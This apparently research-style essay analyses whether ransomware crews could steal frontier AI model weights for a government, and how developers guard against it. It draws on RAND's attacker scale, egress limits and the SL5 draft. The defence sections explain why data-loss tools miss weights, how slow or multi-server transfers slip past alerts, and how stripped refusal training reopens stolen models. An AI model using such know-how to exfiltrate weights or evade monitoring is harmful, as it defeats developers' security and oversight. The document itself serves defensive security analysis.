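# Could Ransomware Crews Steal AI Model Weights for a State?

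## Model weights, ransomware crews and the terms used to rate attackers

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has the full set can run the model on their own hardware, so thieves have a reason to want the weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best of its time. Most writing on this risk concerns intelligence services. Ransomware crews are criminal groups that extort organisations by encrypting their data, threatening to publish it, or both. They are relevant because they already break into large networks and copy data out, and because many of them work from countries whose governments leave them alone. A government that wanted a model but did not want to steal it itself might consider hiring such a crew.

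### What weights are and why the files are large

The US research organisation RAND set many of the terms for this subject in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which uses "weights" for all the parameters a model learns, including the "biases" that specialists count separately. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a finished model costs far less. RAND's estimate at the time was under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief with the weights avoids the training cost but, according to RAND, still needs the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture is a much smaller secret than the weights, and an expert might infer it from their structure.

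The developer also loses control over how people use a stolen model. Some safeguards, such as filters on user requests and logs of user activity, run on the developer's servers, so a copy running elsewhere lacks them. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. A stolen copy keeps this safeguard because it is part of the weights, but further training can undo it. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove such safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, thieves would also face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressure that gives companies a reason to deploy models carefully.

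That report identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. Both statements can be true because a model can leak without a break-in.

The size of a model's weight files is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. A model with one trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or one terabyte at one byte. Frontier developers often don't disclose parameter counts, so outsiders have to estimate them. RAND estimated that frontier weights take up terabytes, based on an outside estimate for GPT-4, and suggested checking such figures against the ratio of parameters to file size in models whose weights are public. RAND's figure is probably accurate only to an order of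 magnitude. Developers also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so a company may hold many large files worth stealing.

RAND assumes that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) starts from a similar point, that a thief has to move far more data to take a model than to take individual customers' records, and adds that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. The paper does not demonstrate this second claim, but the assumption looks safe, because half a customer database still contains thousands of usable records, while a model missing half its parameters is of little use.

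### How the ransomware trade is organised

*Ransomware Evolution*, a history by the security company Secureworks (with data to June 2021), begins in the late 1980s, when a medical researcher tried to extort other researchers through malware on floppy disks. Such attacks stayed uncommon until the mid-2000s. In 2013 the makers of CryptoLocker made ransomware a viable business by combining strong encryption with payment in cryptocurrency, according to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 paper by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency. CryptoLocker's operators collected about $3 million over nine months.

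Ransomware campaigns in the mid-2010s spread automatically to large numbers of victims, usually reaching one machine or a handful in each place, and few victims paid. From 2015, some groups instead broke into an organisation's network, moved through it by hand and encrypted as much as they could. They attacked fewer victims and demanded much larger ransoms. In 2020 the Maze group reportedly demanded an average of $4.8 million per victim.

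Hands-on intrusion takes labour, which ransomware groups found by dividing the work. Secureworks describes three roles. Operators, the core group, build and maintain the malware and usually negotiate with victims. Affiliates, individuals or small teams, carry out the intrusions for a share of the ransom. The advertised shares ranged from 25–40% in one operation to 75–90% in another. Initial access brokers break into networks and sell access to the highest bidder. Operators interview prospective affiliates and sometimes ask for proof of past earnings, and one group, Babuk, wanted a $15,000 deposit. The teams are small. REvil, among the best known of these operations, could support ten affiliates at a time, and Babuk claimed room for two.

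A "crew" is therefore often a temporary partnership. The NCSC notes that a different criminal can perform each step of an attack and sell the result to the next, so investigators often cannot attribute an incident to one group. Some gangs did resemble companies, such as EvilCorp, which the NCSC describes as having offices, salaries and sick pay. But *LLMs & Ransomware*, published in December 2025 by the security company SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, reports that the big-name gangs had declined under police pressure and sanctions, and that small, short-lived crews had taken their place. An analyst who rates "a ransomware crew" today is therefore more likely to be rating a handful of people than a company-like organization.

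As organisations got better at preparing for attacks, crews also began to copy data before encrypting it and to threaten to publish it. Combining the two threats is called double extortion. Secureworks first saw the tactic in April 2019, in operations with the Snatch ransomware. Late that year the group behind Maze adopted it fully and set up a website, known as a leak site, for the files of victims who refused to pay. By June 2021 Secureworks was tracking 27 operations that used double extortion. Some crews dropped encryption altogether and relied on the stolen data alone, which is called data-theft extortion. Around the turn of 2021, for example, the Clop group stole data from users of Accellion FTA, a file-transfer product, and never deployed its ransomware against them.

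It is hard to tell how far the trade has moved in this direction. *Out of the Crypt* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, gives several figures. Encryption featured in 78% of Unit 42's own extortion cases in 2025, after four years near or above 90%. In Google's count, data theft and extortion rose from about 2% of incidents in 2020 to 15% in 2025. At the firm Resilience, extortion-only incidents reached 65% in the second half of 2025. Each company counts its own cases, and they are evidently not all counting the same thing, so the direction of the change is better supported than any of the numbers.

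A crew that makes its money from data theft regularly moves data out of other people's networks, which is part of what stealing weights requires. But its standard of success is lower, because any sensitive portion of the files is enough to frighten a victim, and the victim has to know about the theft.

Crews also seldom target a particular company. The NCSC found that criminals gain most of their access opportunistically, gather it in bulk and then filter it for victims likely to pay, and that pursuing a single organisation brings far less return. Secureworks reached a similar view from its own casework. The National Crime Agency judged that some high-profile Russian-language groups have links with the Russian state, but that in most cases these links very likely go no further than tolerance. SentinelLABS has since described state-aligned hackers moonlighting as ransomware affiliates.

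### Egress, data-loss prevention and dwell time

Exfiltration is copying data out of a network without permission. Egress is any data leaving a network, legitimate or not, and an egress limit caps how much may leave in a given time. Data-loss prevention (DLP) is software that inspects outgoing data and flags or blocks what looks sensitive or unusually large. Unit 42 advises companies to run DLP where data leaves their cloud services, individual machines and networks, to establish what normal egress looks like, and to raise an alert when its volume or speed is abnormal. The volume alert matters most against a theft of terabytes.

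Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and the discovery of the intrusion. A short dwell time usually reflects well on the defender, but with ransomware it may not, because the crew reveals the intrusion itself. The NCSC observes that many organisations learn they are victims only at the very end of the attack. Spies try to stay hidden. RAND writes that most advanced persistent threats (APTs), the skilled and often state-backed intruders who keep long-term access to a network, persist for years before discovery. For this, RAND cites a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws the vendor does not yet know about. That study is better evidence of how long an attacker's tools stay secret than of how long intrusions do.

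Dwell times in ordinary ransomware cases are also weak evidence of whether a crew could stay hidden for months, because a crew that announces itself within days had no reason to wait.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND consulted experts from government, the security industry and AI companies and sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class has an upper limit defined by a team, a length of time and a budget. The definitions are still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces them in a study of how to protect research know-how.

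| Class | Comparable at most to | Budget up to | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, for several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority jobs |
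| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; insiders have access but far fewer resources | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, for a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
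| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations the most capable states put first |

RAND's title for OC3 names cybercrime syndicates, but RAND cautions that the titles are only intuitive examples and that the definitions override them. The definitions describe operations rather than groups, so a capable hacker group on an untargeted job counts as OC2. If the NCSC is right that most ransomware intrusions are opportunistic, much of what crews do day to day belongs in OC2. The same people would reach OC3 only by spending months and serious money on one target.

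OC3 is also the most mixed of the classes. It includes both employees with access to the weights and foreign gangs with none, because robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment. In RAND's ratings, experts scored 38 methods of attack for each class from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high), based on the actor in the class best placed to use the method. A high score for OC3 may therefore be based on an insider and not apply to a ransomware crew.

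OC4 attackers have ten times as many people and ten times as much money as OC3 attackers. OC4 is also the first class with state resources, including the ability to intercept communications, and these may matter more than the extra people or money. A ransomware crew backed by a government could conceivably use some of these resources, and it would then fit neither class well.

Each security level, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to the attacker category with the same number, OC1 to OC5. An SL3 system can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and an SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. For SL5, RAND says only that a developer could "plausibly" claim to stop most top-priority state operations. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND generally assigned a countermeasure to the lowest level whose matching attackers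 could feasibly use the attack method it guards against. It judged eight of the 38 methods likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5.

These scores are of limited use here because they are for attacks on an average technology company with only widely available protections, roughly SL1. Each score also covers a single method rather than a whole operation from entry to escape, so a crew could score well on several methods and still fail to combine them inside a well-defended network.

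Judged by RAND's scale alone, crews can probably steal weights from a developer below SL3 and will probably fail against one at SL3 or above. But RAND built the scale from funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and prior access. It leaves out patience and discretion, and barely covers motive. The feasibility scores do reflect whether an attacker would be willing to use a method, given its costs and risks, but only for an attacker assumed to be after the weights already.

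### Fast extortion and a silent theft

A ransomware crew gets paid when the victim learns of the theft. A state client, meaning a government body that pays, tasks or protects criminals in return for stolen data or access, may well prefer that the victim never finds out, and it has little use for a partial copy of the weights. Whether a group built for fast extortion could deliver a complete set undetected depends partly on its people and money, which its place in OC3 roughly indicates. It also depends on the group's tradecraft, meaning the habits, tools and methods it uses in intrusions, and on whether a different paymaster would be enough to change them.

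No published work appears to make this comparison directly. The closest discussion is in two informal posts by Banerjee. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, he raises the possibility that thieves could sell weights to states for $100 million or more, but doubts they are worth that if openly released models trail the frontier by only a couple of months. In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, he allows that a strong shift in favour of cyber attackers might let less capable groups steal weights, but he worries far less about them than about states. Other sources treat the two subjects separately. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes the attacker is an APT, while the NCSC and Secureworks treat stolen data as leverage over the victim. The reasoning that connects these literatures here is therefore original inference, and there is no known case to test it against.

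## What a state client would need from the theft

No government has published what it would want from a stolen model, so analysts have to infer the requirements from how a model could be used. A client would most likely want to run the copy privately, for instance in cyber operations or to speed up its own AI research. These uses imply seven requirements, few of which match what an extortion crew normally delivers.

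| Requirement | Theft for a state client | Data-theft extortion |
|---|---|---|
| Right target | A particular recent model, ideally unreleased | Any files the victim wants to keep private |
| Complete copy | Every weight file, undamaged | A sample of files |
| Means of use | Architecture, tokenizer, serving code, hardware | None |
| Timely delivery | Within months | Little pressure, since personal records stay sensitive for years |
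| Exclusivity | No second buyer and no publication | The crew threatens publication |
| Deniability | No visible link to the government | The crew uses its own brand |
| Secrecy | Until the copy is complete, and perhaps long after | Until the crew makes its demand |

### Getting a model that works

A state has little reason to steal a model that anyone can rent, though the developer could not monitor a stolen copy or cut off access to it. Banerjee sees more value in a model that its developer uses only internally or is still building, especially one that accelerates AI research. If such a model made research five times faster, a lagging country that stole it could get the same acceleration. The crew would have to tell this model apart from the other checkpoints a company stores, some from unfinished or abandoned training runs.

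The copy also has to be complete. A large model's weights are usually split across many files, each holding a different part of the network. Models tolerate small errors in their numbers, which is why developers can store weights at reduced precision, but a model with a missing file generally won't run. A crew would find it hard to check that its copy works, since a proper test means running the model on many expensive chips. The client might discover a problem only after delivery, and by then the developer might have replaced the model. A crew stealing for extortion doesn't face this difficulty because it needs only a sample of the files.

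Running a trained model takes a tokenizer and serving code as well as the architecture and computing power that RAND lists. A tokenizer splits text into the numbered tokens that the model processes, and with the wrong one the model produces nonsense. Serving code spreads the weights across many chips and sends them requests. Public software does this for common architectures, and a state's engineers could probably adapt it to an unusual one. The tokenizer, serving code and architecture details are all small files, and RAND notes that many more employees need to know the architecture than need to read the full weights. The main risk for the state is that a crew without AI expertise would not know to take them.

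The client has to supply its own hardware to run the stolen weights. The United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity, according to a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that the need for hardware could make weights much less valuable to steal. He imagines that training stays at about the level of GPT-4 and developers improve results by using a hundred times more computing power for each answer. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model and would still have to pay to generate the answers, which would cost far more than the training at the scale of today's leading services.

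This argument depends on training costs levelling off, but they haven't. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the cost of large training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars today and cites a projection of more than $1 billion by 2027. Ord also assumes heavy use, but an intelligence service with a few hundred users needs far less hardware than a company with millions of customers.

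A stolen model loses value quickly. Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security, so a Chinese client that received a model seven months late would get roughly what its own industry could already build. Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold a year, through better algorithms and cheaper chips. At that rate, a model that cost $200 million to train, close to the reported figure for Gemini Ultra, would cost about $100 million to match after six months and $50 million after a year. The client would therefore lose much of the model's value if the transfer took months, but a long intrusion beforehand matters little if the crew takes the newest model at the end of it.

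### Exclusivity and deniability

A crew that holds the weights can sell them more than once, and the client has no way to confirm that the crew deleted its own copy. The crew could also threaten to publish the weights unless the developer pays, a form of extortion ransomware crews already practice. Publication would hurt the client as well. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that publicly releasing weights that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists could then use them and nobody could take them back. Even a government unworried by terrorists would lose its advantage over other states.

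States have used criminals before, and deniability is a main reason to hire them. If investigators trace a break-in to a ransomware crew, money is the obvious motive. But the crew's members know something about who paid them, and they may reveal it if police arrest them abroad. The stolen copy could also expose the client. Banerjee points out that a developer could train a model to react to a secret phrase and then try the phrase on a suspicious public service. The client can avoid this test by keeping the copy on closed systems. It would give up little, since Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia has the hardware to sell access at a competitive price.

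### How long the theft has to stay secret

The client needs the theft to stay secret until the last file arrives, because a developer that notices the transfer can close the connection and leave the client with an unusable part of the model. Resuming later may not help, because the developer may have trained the model further in the meantime, and files from two versions generally don't work together. An extortion crew that loses access halfway, by contrast, can still demand a ransom for what it has copied.

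Silence matters less after delivery, because stolen weights keep working even if the developer discovers the theft. By contrast, a company can change stolen passwords, and a government that finds a spy in its email can shut the spy out. PromptRiskDB's *Non-decomissionability of models with open weights*, an entry in an online catalogue of AI risks, notes that the developer of a leaked model has lost control of it and cannot withdraw it. The same is true of a copy on a government's private servers. If nothing else mattered, a crew could announce itself the day after delivery without harming its client, and the noisy habits of ransomware crews would be a much smaller handicap.

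However, the client would probably find the next model harder to steal. If a copy loses half its value every six months, the client would need repeated thefts to keep up with the frontier. Banerjee suggests that attackers might have only "one chance", because developers would tighten security after a theft, but he would not be surprised if they had many, because security is hard. There is little evidence for either guess, but a client that already has undetected access to a developer has more to lose from discovery than a client with none.

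A warned victim can also make the copy less useful. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, for example, defenders can use the original to find and fix the same flaws first. Sarah A (2026), in the short online commentary *The AI in APT*, compares stolen models with Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, and attributes Enigma's defeat to codebreakers probing it until it broke. The analogy is loose, but it fits a client that wants to study a model for weaknesses and exploit them against the people who rely on it. Allied codebreaking was useful only while Germany kept trusting Enigma, and such a client would likewise need the theft to stay secret for as long as the model was in use.

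Discovery could also bring sanctions or other retaliation. There is no confirmed theft of weights to judge by, so the closest guide is the American response to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. According to an Associated Press report that the radio station WYSU (2026) republished in April, the Trump administration promised a crackdown, and its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of running industrial-scale campaigns. A House committee had unanimously passed a bill a day earlier to identify, punish and deter those responsible, according to CNAS. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns* reported that China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

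The US plan to fight distillation attacks might not frighten a potential client much. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that it would worry China's AI laboratories. The US government also had other interests to weigh, since it accused China shortly before a presidential trip to Beijing on which Trump was expected to seek economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked a national strategy to deter state theft or sabotage of AI assets as the most important item on their agenda, ahead of every technical measure, which suggests they do not consider the existing threat of punishment sufficient. However, a break-in is a clearer offence than a breach of a company's terms of use and would probably draw a harsher response.

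The client would suffer most if investigators connected it to the crew. Banerjee thinks a state would suffer diplomatically if the world knew it had stolen a frontier model from the United States. A crew that draws attention to itself gives investigators an early start and a reason to look for a client, though it does not necessarily expose one.

A noisy theft would suit a government that wants one model for use on closed systems, has no covert access to protect and has little left to lose in its relations with the United States. It might also suit a government convinced that one particular model will decide the competition in AI, since it would care less about getting the next one. Either government would still need the theft to go undetected until the copy was complete. The heavily sanctioned governments with the least to lose probably also have the fewest AI chips. China could make much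 better use of the weights, but it has more trade and diplomatic ties to lose.

### State hackers, insiders and research insights

A government that can use frontier weights may well have capable hackers of its own. Those hackers would not sell a second copy, and the government could order them to stay quiet after the theft. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers it implausible that companies could secure their information against a superpower, and proposes defending against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders instead. If that is right, a leading state does not need a crew's skills and would hire one mainly for deniability. A weaker state has more to gain from those skills but may lack the hardware to run the model it buys.

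Recruiting an employee avoids much of the work of breaking in, but size is still a problem because an engineer can memorise an architecture but not a terabyte of weights. Insiders are better suited to stealing research insights, meaning the techniques and know-how behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that one knowledgeable employee can be enough to steal these, and that some of the most valuable ideas are small enough to leak in a casual conversation.

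Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also compare the value of stealing weights with that of stealing insights. Weights provide a capability that the thief can use at once, while an insight can improve several generations of models. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. A state that had stolen the method before its publication could have improved every language model it trained afterwards, though it would not have gained a finished model. The potential gains are large, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

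But a state needs data, engineers and enough computing power to train a model before it can use an insight. Competitors may also work out the same idea without stealing it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that rivals came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The article adds that even a company that instantly understood a rival's innovation would need a new training run, which might take three months.

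Stealing research insights is closer to what extortion crews already do than stealing weights is. Insights are spread across code, documents and messages on many machines. Crews already take such files, and a single document can be useful without the rest. The crew might not recognise an important technique, but the client's researchers could search the files later. A state that wanted help from criminals might therefore do better to ask for research documents than for weights.

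### Distillation as a substitute

Distillation requires no break-in. Someone copying a model this way sends it many prompts and trains their own model on the answers. They can also use the stronger model to clean their training data or grade their own model's attempts at a problem. CNAS stresses that this bypasses the defences companies have built around their weights and means some of the computation happens on American computers.

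The most detailed official allegation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint warning that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and say it makes training significantly faster and cheaper. They assess that the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

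Companies' own figures suggest that the practice has grown. CNAS cites an Anthropic report of more than 16 million exchanges between Claude models and three Chinese companies. An outside researcher estimated that these exchanges totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic considered fraudulent.

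The benefit to the copiers is less certain than the volume of copying. CNAS concedes that nobody outside the companies can measure the benefit properly, because that would require training the same model with and without the distilled data. Some details in the agencies' warning look wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 first appeared. The general allegation has more support, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each reported distillation campaigns, though all three have a commercial interest in the matter.

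Unlike a single theft of weights, distillation can continue with each new model, which is an advantage for a state. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to CNAS. A developer that discovers a campaign can close accounts, but operators replace them, and the copier keeps whatever its model has already learned. In one case, a single network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

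Distillation still produces only an imitation, and it doesn't work on a model that outsiders can't query. Developers can also make distillation less effective. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes the agencies' advice that developers vary answers, limit the reasoning their models reveal, and send suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them. If these measures work, distillation will become a poorer substitute for stolen weights, and the weights will be worth more.

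### What a state would pay a crew

A crew can charge only for what its client could not get more easily elsewhere. Suppose the client pays on delivery and falls back on its best alternative if the theft fails. The most it should pay is then:

P = V − A − (q/p) × C

V is the value of a working copy, A is the net value of the best alternative, p is the chance that the crew delivers, q is the chance that the operation exposes the client, and C is the client's loss if it is exposed.

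This example sets V at $100 million, the low end of Banerjee's guess at what a state might pay, and uses invented numbers for the rest. If distillation and stolen research are worth $60 million to the client, exposure would cost it $20 million, and p and q are both 20%, the client should pay at most $20 million. If p, the chance of delivery, is only 10%, the maximum falls to zero. A crew with a 20% chance of earning $20 million would make $4 million on average, before expenses. That is less than the $4.8 million that Maze reportedly demanded from its average victim in 2020, although victims often pay less than a crew demands, or nothing.

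The price could be much higher for an unreleased model with abilities that no alternative provides, because A would then be small. A government can also offer the crew protection from arrest alongside cash. Protection requires little of the government and may be worth a great deal to the crew, so a deal is possible even if the cash price is low.

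## How frontier developers guard weights against copying

A thief who has broken into an AI company's network still has to reach the weights, read them and get them out. Most published detail on stopping this covers what developers should build rather than what they have built. The two fullest sets of recommendations come from RAND and from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029. The task force's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is meant for defence against the most capable states, so it goes well beyond what a developer would need against a ransomware crew working alone.

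### Who can reach the weights

At SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, RAND recommends keeping the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that aren't also used for less secure work. Employees would not be able to make extra copies, and even authorised staff would work through software designed to stop them extracting the full weights. RAND would let up to 100 people run their own code on the weights with a cap on the output, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies.

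These limits make most stolen accounts useless for copying a model, which is a real obstacle for crews that take whatever access they can get, as the NCSC says most do. But the limits also make the staff who still have access obvious targets. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The limits also protect only the copies the company controls. Suppliers that run models for other companies hold copies too, and RAND warns that a second, less secure copy can undo good protection of the first.

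Requiring two people to approve an action guards against a single bribed employee or stolen account. RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code, and that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, approve each full copy of the weights. An intruder who controlled several employees' computers could still supply both approvals. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code around the weights takes effect, so other staff have time to notice and block it.

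The SL5 draft extends the two-person rule to the rooms that house the machines and requires close vetting of anyone who enters them unescorted. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough without government help. A hostile intelligence service is more likely than a foreign extortion crew to try to exploit this weakness, because it has more experience recruiting and placing agents.

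### Isolated machines and encryption in use

At SL4, the weights sit in a physically separate system with a few defined connections to the outside. Each connection passes through simple hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. In the SL5 draft, the weights sit in a "Weight Enclave", a group of machines in a single building, inside a larger company network that has no outside connections. Only code the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run in the enclave, and most research happens elsewhere on the network.

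Isolation blocks the usual route from an employee's laptop to a valuable server, but attackers can still use approved connections, people and storage media that cross the boundary, and equipment that was compromised before it arrived. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

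Isolation is also awkward for a model with paying customers, who need to reach it over the internet. The SL5 draft is mainly meant for a company close to automating its own AI research, whose best model earns more from internal work than from sales. Such a company would lose less revenue by cutting the model off from the internet. A state client would probably want that kind of model most, so the strictest isolation is easiest for the models whose theft would do the most damage.

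Ordinary encryption protects stored files, but a chip needs decrypted weights to run the model. Confidential computing narrows this gap by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware, which runs approved code and releases only the model's answers. Someone with full control of the surrounding computer would then find only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, though the technology for AI chips was not ready for production in mid-2024.

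Hardware protection still has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues write that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the computer's main processor instead of controlling access to their own memory, and that the threat models for commercial chips leave out physical attacks. They add that existing designs cannot stop someone from combining permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. The lack of protection from physical attack probably matters little against a crew working from abroad. The other weaknesses could matter to any intruder who got into the system, though exploiting them would take unusual skill.

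### Monitoring and data-loss prevention

Monitoring is for cases where the first three controls fail to keep an intruder away from readable weights. At SL3, RAND recommends automated alerts for jumps in traffic, unusually long connections and large amounts of output that no human could read, with staff checking samples by hand. At SL4, which is much stricter, every communication has to match a short list of known behaviours, anything else raises an alert, and hardware prevents anyone from editing the logs. The company also runs test software inside the protected setup that repeatedly tries to contact the internet, to check whether the isolation works.

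An alert during the transfer helps only if somebody recognises it and acts before the last file leaves, and a slow transfer is harder to notice. RAND also suggests decoys, such as a fake set of weights on a server that no employee has reason to open, though many of its experts thought decoys ineffective.

Data-loss prevention (DLP) is a standard part of corporate monitoring. The US government's catalogue of security controls, which the SL5 draft builds on, lists DLP tools among many ways to prevent exfiltration, including traffic analysis, disconnecting networks and regular tests. How useful DLP is depends on the kind of data a company wants to protect, and it suits weights poorly for several reasons.

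Data loss prevention (DLP) tools typically look for recognisable content, such as the format of a payment card number, a label like "confidential" or the fingerprint of a known document. Weights are long runs of numbers without words, names or labels, so they look much like any other large binary file to a scanner. A fingerprint can identify only exact copies of a file, and because training keeps changing the weights, the company would need a new fingerprint for every checkpoint.

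Companies also tend to install DLP where employees share documents, such as on laptops, in email and in cloud storage. Weights are stored on servers in data centres and should never pass through those places. The volume alert that Unit 42 recommends fits the problem better, but AI companies regularly move terabytes of training data and checkpoints. A threshold high enough to avoid constant false alarms might therefore miss a thief who copies the weights slowly.

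DLP is more useful for research notes and for the small files that a thief would want alongside the weights, such as design documents and serving code. These are much closer to what it was designed to protect.

### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit applies to all outgoing data, so a disguised file uses as much of the allowance as an undisguised one. Even if every alarm failed, stealing the weights would take at least as long as their size divided by the permitted rate. Thiergart and colleagues therefore treat the limit as a backstop for the other controls, and want hardware to enforce it so that an intruder who takes over the software cannot raise it.

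| Recommendation | Example limit | What it covers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL3 | Less than 1% of the weights' size a year | One of three options for staff who work with the weights | A server with a restricted output channel |
| RAND, SL4 | 5% of the weights' size a year | All network connections out of the protected setup | Hardware, such as cables with little capacity |
| RAND, SL5 | 50 GB a month | Everything that leaves an isolated network, including disks and paper | Review and approval by several people |
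| SL5 draft | Not yet set | Data leaving each Weight Enclave over the network | Hardware |

RAND offers these numbers as examples and says the SL4 threshold needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, the SL5 figure would allow twelve times as much data out in a year as the SL4 figure, even though SL5 is the higher security level. The SL5 draft tells companies to set their own threshold based on the size of the model and the attackers they expect.

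The draft's cap assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. If it isn't, a limit high enough for normal work would also allow theft, and the draft says the company then needs other controls. To keep outputs small, a company can do data-heavy work inside the enclave, combine results before releasing them, and remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. Anything too big for the limit travels on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make it infeasible to train a single model across several sites, and they ask others for ideas.

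Compression could reduce the necessary output further. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested how small a language model's answers can become. A common compression program shrinks text to about a third of its size, and methods that use a language model to predict the text shrink it to about a tenth. Tuning the predicting model to the subject roughly halved the size again. Asking for a shorter answer and compressing that reduced the size to about 3% of the original.

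The same paper's most extreme method sends only ten bits. A weaker model outside the protected area drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, which a stronger model answers. On easier tests, this corrected 23% to 72% of the weaker model's failures on problems that a stronger model could solve. On one set of school maths problems, however, the weaker model corrected 19% by answering its own questions, against 23% with the stronger model's help, so much of the gain there evidently came from a second attempt. Compression that preserves the answer exactly is a safer basis for a tighter limit.

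The assumption that models are large also needs care. RAND advises companies to calculate limits as if each weight took up only four bits, because models still perform well at that precision. It adds that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities in a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. RAND suggests assuming an effective size at most a tenth of the real one, and warns that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

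RAND's experts disagreed more sharply about rate limits than about most measures. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them both ineffective and very disruptive. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different models in mind. A few hundred researchers using an unreleased model might need little more than text from it, but a public service handles much more data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies that serve models often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres, whereas the SL4 example would allow a one-terabyte model about 50 GB a year.

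A public service runs on many machines, so limiting the data each one sends out does little unless the company also limits the total. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. The theft could be over before anyone had time to react. For a model with millions of users, a hard cap has to be so high that the company also needs a way to check what is in the traffic.

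### Checking a model's answers for hidden data

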